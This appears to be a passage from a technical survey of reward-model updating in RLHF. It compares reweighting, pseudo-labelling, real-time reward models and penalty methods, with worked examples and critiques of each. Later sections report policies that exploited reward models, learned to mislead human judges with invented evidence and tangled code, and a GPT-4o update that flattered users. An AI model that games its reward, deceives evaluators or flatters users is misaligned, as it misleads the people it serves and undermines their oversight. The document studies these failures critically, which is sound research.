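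Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error with N comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the corrected model's loss on the current policy's comparisons exceeds the lowest loss its architecture allows by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and 𝕽 measures how easily models of this kind fit random labels. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows. But the second term falls only as 1/√N, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes 100 times as many comparisons.

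Weights can get very large. In the first-date example, only about one in 17,000 of the original comparisons would compare the invented ending with the full summary, so a dataset of 100,000 would contain about six. For the optimal policy at β = 0.1, each would get a weight of about 3,500, and together they would dominate the fit. If labellers got two of the six wrong, reweighting would magnify those mistakes too.

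### What the weights contribute

In the language-model experiments, a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork model acted as the gold reward model and labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers. After every 100,000 training samples, the team computed new weights, retrained the reward model on the same pairs, and continued from the current policy. The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that the gold reward model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers.

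| Policy and task | DPO | PPO | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (with GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs (three). The gain for Pythia 2.8B is large partly because its PPO baseline was weak, performing much worse than DPO. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, raising Pythia 1B's win rate from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Retraining the reward model made a run take about a fifth longer.

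However, the method changes more than the reward model. At each new stage, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting policy, and the team resets PPO's value function and optimiser. They tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
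| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points, which leaves about 4 points for everything else. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 points for the full method and 2.7 for PPO, so a 4-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence that the other changes help.

Even the remaining gain may have little to do with the weights. Ackermann and colleagues smoothed them heavily to keep a few comparisons from dominating:

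$$w' = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

If the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write a pair as the starting policy was, the exponent alone would reduce the pair's weight to about 1.1. Because the fraction inside the brackets is also capped at 10, no weight can exceed about 1.002. Weights can fall further, to about 0.90 for a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. The reward model therefore trains on nearly the same data as before, with slightly less weight on pairs the current policy has stopped writing.

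Making the weights stronger had no consistent effect on the win rate. Without the fraction, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for PPO. At 0.03, the pair in the example would have a weight of 20 instead of 1.1. The team also got better results when they retrained every 100,000 samples than every 25,000 or 50,000, although in theory they should retrain after every policy update. They suggest this is because PPO's value function is inaccurate for a while after each change of reward model.

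Ackermann and colleagues' experiments don't show that importance weights correct distribution shift, though the shift may still cause much of the decline under a fixed reward model. A retrained reward model may simply make different random errors, so that the policy can no longer exploit some errors specific to the old one. Retraining on equally weighted comparisons would test this, but the experiments didn't include that control.

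Their toy problem, where a policy chooses points on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units, supports the theory better. There they used the weights without smoothing. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

### Labels from the policy's own answers

Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024, also trains the reward model on new answers. One version treats agreement between answers as a sign of quality. In Ackermann and colleagues' implementation, the policy generates ten answers to each prompt, and another network groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four answers, one of them becomes the preferred answer in a new comparison, and an answer from another group becomes the rejected one.

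This method is reasonable if good answers resemble one another and bad answers vary, as they might in arithmetic. It fails once the policy has learned an exploit. Of ten first-date summaries from the overoptimised policy, about nine would have the invented ending, so the method would label those nine as better than the full summary.

In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on summaries, RLP did worse than PPO with both policies they tried. With Pythia 1B, RLP scored 57.1 per cent and PPO scored 62.9 per cent. However, they had no public RLP code to work from, and RLP trained on a third fewer samples.

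Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, instead use the policy's progress to label answers. They alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward model:

- To update the policy, they have it write five answers to each prompt, rank them with the current reward model, and train on the resulting pairs with DPO.
- To update the reward model, they have the old and new policies answer the same prompts and label the new policy's answer as preferred. They mix these comparisons with pairs that the original reward model ranked.

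Labels that come from such a rule instead of a person are called pseudo-labels. These pseudo-labels rely on the assumption that a policy trained to score higher also writes better answers, which stops being true under overoptimisation.

Shi and colleagues add two safeguards, but both depend on the old reward model. They keep the policy checkpoint whose answers most often outscore the old policy's, and stop if its answers do so less than 60 per cent of the time. They also discard a comparison if the old answer outscores the new one by more than a standard deviation.

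The first-date example shows how this can go wrong. The table compares the starting policy with two optimised policies, before any filtering. The two summaries in each remaining pair are equally good.

| New policy | True quality | Win rate according to the old reward model | Correct pseudo-labels | Wrong pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal at β = 0.2 | 0.89 | 70% | 66% | 5% |
| Optimal at β = 0.1 | −0.76 | 96% | 8% | 88% |

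If these were two checkpoints from the same run, the selection rule would keep the worse one. The filter wouldn't help either, because the old reward model gives the invented ending the highest score.

Pseudo-labels can still be useful if policy training stops before the policy's peak, as in the first row. Training draws on many scores, so random errors partly cancel, and the new policy's answers may be better overall even when individual scores are wrong. The filter also keeps close pairs in which the old reward model scores the old answer slightly higher, and there the pseudo-label can correct the model's ranking rather than repeat it.

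Shi and colleagues used Mutual-Taught to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as judge. The policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent, while three iterations of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2. But much of that lead existed before the reward model changed. After one policy update, when both methods had used the same reward model, Mutual-Taught led by 38.4 to 33.6 per cent. Checkpoint selection or a higher learning rate may explain that early lead.

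They tested the reward models more directly by training another policy, Mistral 7B, once with each version. Its win rate was 42.0 per cent with the original reward model, 45.5 after one update and 46.8 after two. This is decent evidence that the updates helped, and that the benefit wasn't limited to the policy that supplied the answers.

However, all of the increase in average RewardBench accuracy, from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent, came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7. The changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Shi and colleagues think the policy was already strongest at reasoning, so its answers made better training data there.

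The type of pseudo-label mattered too. Training the reward model only on pairs ranked by the original reward model lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points compared with training it on the mixture. Training it only on comparisons between the old and new policies hurt the policy less but slightly reduced the reward model's accuracy.

### Updating at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates part of the reward model after every policy step. R2M gives the scoring head an extra input from the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its last layer computes for each token. An attention layer combines these into a single list, giving more weight to tokens that match the reward model's own representation of the answer. The scoring head then receives a mixture of this list and the reward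 model's own representation, which has all the weight at first and never falls below 60 or 70 per cent of the mixture, depending on the policy.

In the chat experiments, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new comparison, so the labels come from the reward model itself. Training on these comparisons updates only the attention layer and the scoring head, so it takes little compute.

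The loss gives 70 per cent of its weight to the usual Bradley–Terry term and 30 per cent to a term that penalises spreading preference evenly over the eight answers. Huang and colleagues standardise the scores within each group before computing the second term, so multiplying every score by ten leaves that term unchanged. It can therefore change only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, although they say it widens the gaps. It favours a pattern in which one answer scores far above the rest.

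The table compares R2M with other reward models, all used with RLOO. The chat columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows win rates against reference summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled comparisons | 30.5 | 22.8 | 67.3 |
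| Scoring head updated on its own rankings | 31.0 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

Updating the scoring head on its own rankings improved chat results slightly but lowered summarisation results by more than 8 points. Adding the policy's hidden states improved results, but only when the new layers trained on them. Replacing those states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's result to 25.4 per cent. Removing the Bradley–Terry term gave 31.5 per cent and removing the spacing term gave 32.3 per cent, so both terms contributed.

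The hidden states contain information about whether an answer exploits the reward model. Huang and colleagues sorted answers by hand into exploits and normal answers, then measured how similar their hidden states were. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploits and 0.75 among the normal answers, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A scoring head could use this difference to penalise exploits, but it could equally use it to reward them, because the labels come from the reward model's own ranking.

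R2M also became more accurate on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The trained versions matched those labels 77.4 and 78.6 per cent of the time, against 72.3 per cent for the fixed reward model. The gain might come from following the policy as it changes, or simply from combining the representations of two pretrained networks. Training R2M on hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a test.

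Their other evidence for R2M is weaker. They prove a lower upper bound on its error, but that doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The bound also depends on how closely the combined representation matches an ideal one that nobody can observe. They present R2M's higher reward scores during training as a good sign, but scores also rise under overoptimisation. The chat runs lasted only 100 steps, which gave errors little time to build up.

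### How an error becomes a label

Training a reward model on pairs it ranked itself can reinforce its mistakes. In the first-date example, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 produces the invented ending only 4.6 per cent of the time, but about a third of groups of eight summaries contain at least one summary with that ending, and the reward model scores it highest. That summary then becomes the preferred answer in a new comparison, usually against the full summary.

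The next table shows how the invented ending's lead over the full summary changes during training, with steps of size 0.5 applied directly to the two scores. The last column shows the lead if training used average human labels instead. The true lead is −2.

| Training steps | Lead with the reward model's own labels | Lead with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.48 | −1.50 |

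Ten steps of training on its own labels turn the reward model's fairly harmless error on this comparison into a serious one. The optimal policy at the same β now writes the invented ending 98 per cent of the time, even though the fall in the reward model's loss on the comparison, from 0.31 to 0.08, looks like successful learning.

Huang and colleagues argue that their spacing term is robust to noise, but this assumes that errors average zero and are independent between answers. An exploit raises the score every time it appears, so the errors it causes accumulate.

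### Checking new output against old human judgements

Frequent updates can use sources other than the reward model's own rankings. In the work on written critiques described earlier, Wang and colleagues use a second network to estimate the reward where no human critique exists. This second network is also subject to distribution shift as training changes the generative model's critiques.

Wang and colleagues correct the second network with human critiques that they already have. When a comparison comes with a human critique, they can check the generative model's latest critique against it and calculate the actual reward. The second network takes the prompt, both answers and the generative model's critique as input, and learns to predict that reward by minimising the squared error. It then scores the generative model's critiques of comparisons that have no human critique. They report that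 this works about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

Old human judgements remain useful here because the answers under review don't change. If an annotator noted a historical error in an answer, that note can help check any later critique of the same answer. Nobody has commented on the new answers a policy writes, so the method doesn't apply directly to reward models that score a changing policy. Developers who retrain in rounds fill that gap with new human labels.

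The critique scorer also depends on accurate matching. GPT-5 mini, which does the matching, agreed with hand labels on 86 per cent of the 49 test examples. Wang and colleagues found that the reward was prone to exploitation without the limit on extra points, presumably because a model can cover more of the annotator's points by listing every fault it can think of.

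## How reliable a reward model is after an update

Retraining can remove a serious exploit while leaving a reward model's test accuracy almost unchanged. In the first-date example, retraining corrected the score of the invented ending and raised the optimal policy's true quality at β = 0.1 from −0.76 to 1.00. But only about one in 5,000 pairs of summaries from the starting policy contains such an ending, so the correction raised accuracy on those pairs overall by 0.02 percentage points.

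An ordinary test set would not show that an update had fixed an exploit, because the gain in accuracy would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. With 10,000 comparisons and accuracy near 78 per cent, the standard error is about 0.4 points. An update can also raise accuracy on ordinary pairs by several points but leave the exploit in place.

Malik and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between good reward models, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that accuracy doesn't fully reflect overoptimisation.

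### Checking the updated model

The most direct check is to have people compare answers from the current policy, then see how often the old and new reward models agree with their choices. In the example, a hundred labelled comparisons from the overoptimised policy would include about 21 between a full summary and an invented ending, and labellers would disagree with the old reward model on about 18. Developers have to keep these labels out of the training data. They should also optimise a policy against the new reward model first, since the next policy may write something different.

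A reward model can be accurate overall and still misjudge the highest-scoring answers. To check for this, developers can pair each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and group the pairs by the predicted chance that the policy's answer wins. If the reward model predicts a 90 per cent win rate for the top group but people prefer the policy's answer in only 60 per cent of those pairs, it overrates the answers that optimisation will make more common. A hundred labels in that group are enough to reveal such a large gap. Raw scores from before and after the update aren't comparable, because retraining can shift their zero point and scale.

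Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why the top scores matter so much. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting policy's answers to a prompt do this, the share under the optimal policy changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all of them.

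Suppose half the answers agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95 per cent score 0, and the other 5 per cent, which are especially warm and confident, score 2. Corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.1), and at β = 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 50 to 33 per cent. At β = 0.2 it rises from 50 to 88 per cent, because the few answers that score 2 dominate m₁.

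Shapira and colleagues add that agreement barely changes if the starting policy is confident of the facts, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is true only when optimisation is weak. At β = 0.1, the invented ending became dominant even though it was very rare at first.

An outside benchmark can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually judge a reward model by the policy it trains, which is expensive and noisy. Human approval is also often both the training signal and the test, so the test tends to miss errors in the training signal. A benchmark therefore helps most when it relies on something other than the original labels, such as questions with known answers. Developers also need to run it at many checkpoints, because a single final score can't show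 whether the policy never improved or improved and then declined.

### Retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues tracked outside benchmarks during training and also tested whether retraining would help. They trained their counselling policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, for 200 steps against a reward model fitted to about 30,000 comparisons. At intervals they tested it on MindEval, where the policy talks with 50 simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The rating peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, about 60 per cent of the policy's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

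In a separate run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to reward wrongly, such as asking several questions at once or lecturing the patient on why a technique works. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new comparisons from replies written during training. Each comparison paired two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one habit.

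Baldo and colleagues added these comparisons to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.61 per cent, against 78.48 for the old one. A policy trained against it again improved on MindEval, then declined as its reward score kept rising. They describe the exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

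That description seems too strong. At least six of the 15 habits listed in the new run closely match earlier ones, including stacked questions, long restatements of what the patient said, and menus of options. Retraining may therefore have only partly corrected the habits it targeted. These habits could still have become rarer, but Baldo and colleagues don't report how often each occurred in the new run. They also don't report the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of the new kind, which would show how well it learned the corrections.

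Some exploits were new, such as ending a conversation with a single cold word like "Night." Many of the original 20 habits made replies longer, so the added comparisons may have made the reward model favour short replies too much.

No person labelled the added comparisons, and the way Baldo and colleagues chose them could have preserved old errors. The preferred reply had to score highly under the old reward model, so any exploit the list had missed was more likely to appear in that reply than in the rejected one. The result is decent evidence that one round of fixing known faults isn't enough, but it comes from a single task with no repeated runs. It also doesn't show what new human labels would do. In simulation, Wolf and colleagues found that fresh labels in each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

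### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

Here hⱼ is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 if it doesn't, the sum covers the penalties active at step t, and λ is 0.5. A counselling reply that scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks several questions at once would get a reward of 0.4, less than a reply that scores 0.9 and has neither habit.

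Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for flaws in answers that scored above the average for their prompt, and proposes a penalty if it finds the same flaw under at least two prompts. A second pass rejects proposals that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the active penalties, and a penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so policy training doesn't wait for it.

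The table shows the results for counselling and for short stories, which a language model scored from 0 to 100 on EQ-Bench. The last column averages the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Benchmark | Reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| EQ-Bench | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
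| EQ-Bench | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Comparing the best checkpoints is fairer, because developers who followed the benchmark would stop training near the peak. By this measure, the penalties added 0.23 points in counselling rather than 0.45, and 3.2 points in stories rather than 4.8. But the penalties also made it less important to stop at the right time. Without them, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

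About half of the counselling gain at the end of training came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas. That rating rose by 1.14, from 2.52 to 3.66, while the others rose by 0.19 to 0.35. The penalties target much the same faults as this criterion, so the smaller gains on the other four are better evidence that the counselling itself improved.

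Language models also did all the judging. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations. Ratings of the same conversations by two other models gave gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the result doesn't depend on GLM 5.2 as the judge. However, different models may share the same preferences, and Baldo and colleagues report no ratings from clinicians or readers.

The penalties worked similarly when the policy wrote up to four replies in each training conversation. But every experiment trained on one task at a time, and mixing tasks might produce exploits that are harder to spot. The method also can't correct a habit until it appears in the policy's answers. Outsiders can't reproduce the counselling results, because the conversations and the reward model are private. Baldo and colleagues say the method needs fewer resources than retraining, but they give no figures,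 and a language model has to check every answer.

### When people approve wrong answers

New human labels help only if people can still judge the policy's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people misjudged answers before and after policy optimisation. In a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

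The reading task used two learned reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. The programming reward came from a program that ran two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. The table gives percentages before and after optimisation.

| Task and reward | People's errors | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
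| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After optimisation, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, people judged correctness less accurately than they would have by guessing. The optimised policies invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

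Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that training on the reading task cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and Fluri also found that training cut short about a third of the programming problems.

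They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign of overoptimisation. When they cut the passages again, the newer model did barely better than guessing, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had told them that the restrictions were deliberate, since real labellers also work with limited information, but the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions.

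Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment under the corrected conditions. The measured error rates still show that people can get worse at judging a policy when its reward can't distinguish correct answers from plausible ones, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which also suggests that the original reward was the problem.

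### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

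The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weights can be enough to cause such a shift. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

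OpenAI's usual checks missed the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and relied on the users' response. A trial that measures what users like is a weak check on a reward that is also based on what users like. OpenAI has since called the launch a mistake and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

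This case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed the model's memory and training data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Thumbs-up ratings differ from preference comparisons, since users rate one answer at a time and may be judging advice about their own lives. Even so, the case shows that approval from real users can change a deployed model in ways its developers don't want.

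### Why retraining on such labels makes the fault worse

Suppose a correct answer and a wrong one are equally likely under the starting policy. At first the policy's arguments for the wrong answer are clumsy, and labellers prefer that answer 41 per cent of the time. The fitted reward model then scores the correct answer 0.36 higher, and at β = 0.2 the optimal policy gives it about six times as often as the wrong one. Later the policy's arguments improve, and labellers prefer the wrong answer 65 per cent of the time. After retraining, the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.62 higher, and the optimal policy gives it 22 times as often as the correct one. The 41 and 65 per cent figures are acceptance rates from the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, treated here as preference rates.

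When people prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, collecting more labels of the same kind only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model. As the policy stops writing clumsy wrong answers, more of the new comparisons are between two persuasive ones. Those labels show which answer persuades people better, but may contain no information about which is true. A reward model trained on its own rankings also repeats its mistakes, but here the mistake comes from people, so checking against more human labels of the same kind won't reveal it. Test accuracy may even rise, because the test labels contain the same error.

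In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator adjust to each other and end up with the same blind spots. To break the cycle, the people who check the policy need better information than those who supplied the training labels, such as the full source document, enough time to read it, or a known correct answer.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues show how a labeller bias towards agreement can carry over into the learned reward, and they report that such biases changed the policy's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the starting policy's level. For a single prompt where agreement would otherwise rise, this works out at

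$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

In the earlier example with β = 0.2, a penalty of 0.4 points on every agreeing answer reduces their share from 88 per cent to 50. To apply the penalty, developers need to know which of the user's beliefs are false and detect when an answer agrees with them. The penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so the policy in the example still agrees with the false belief half the time.
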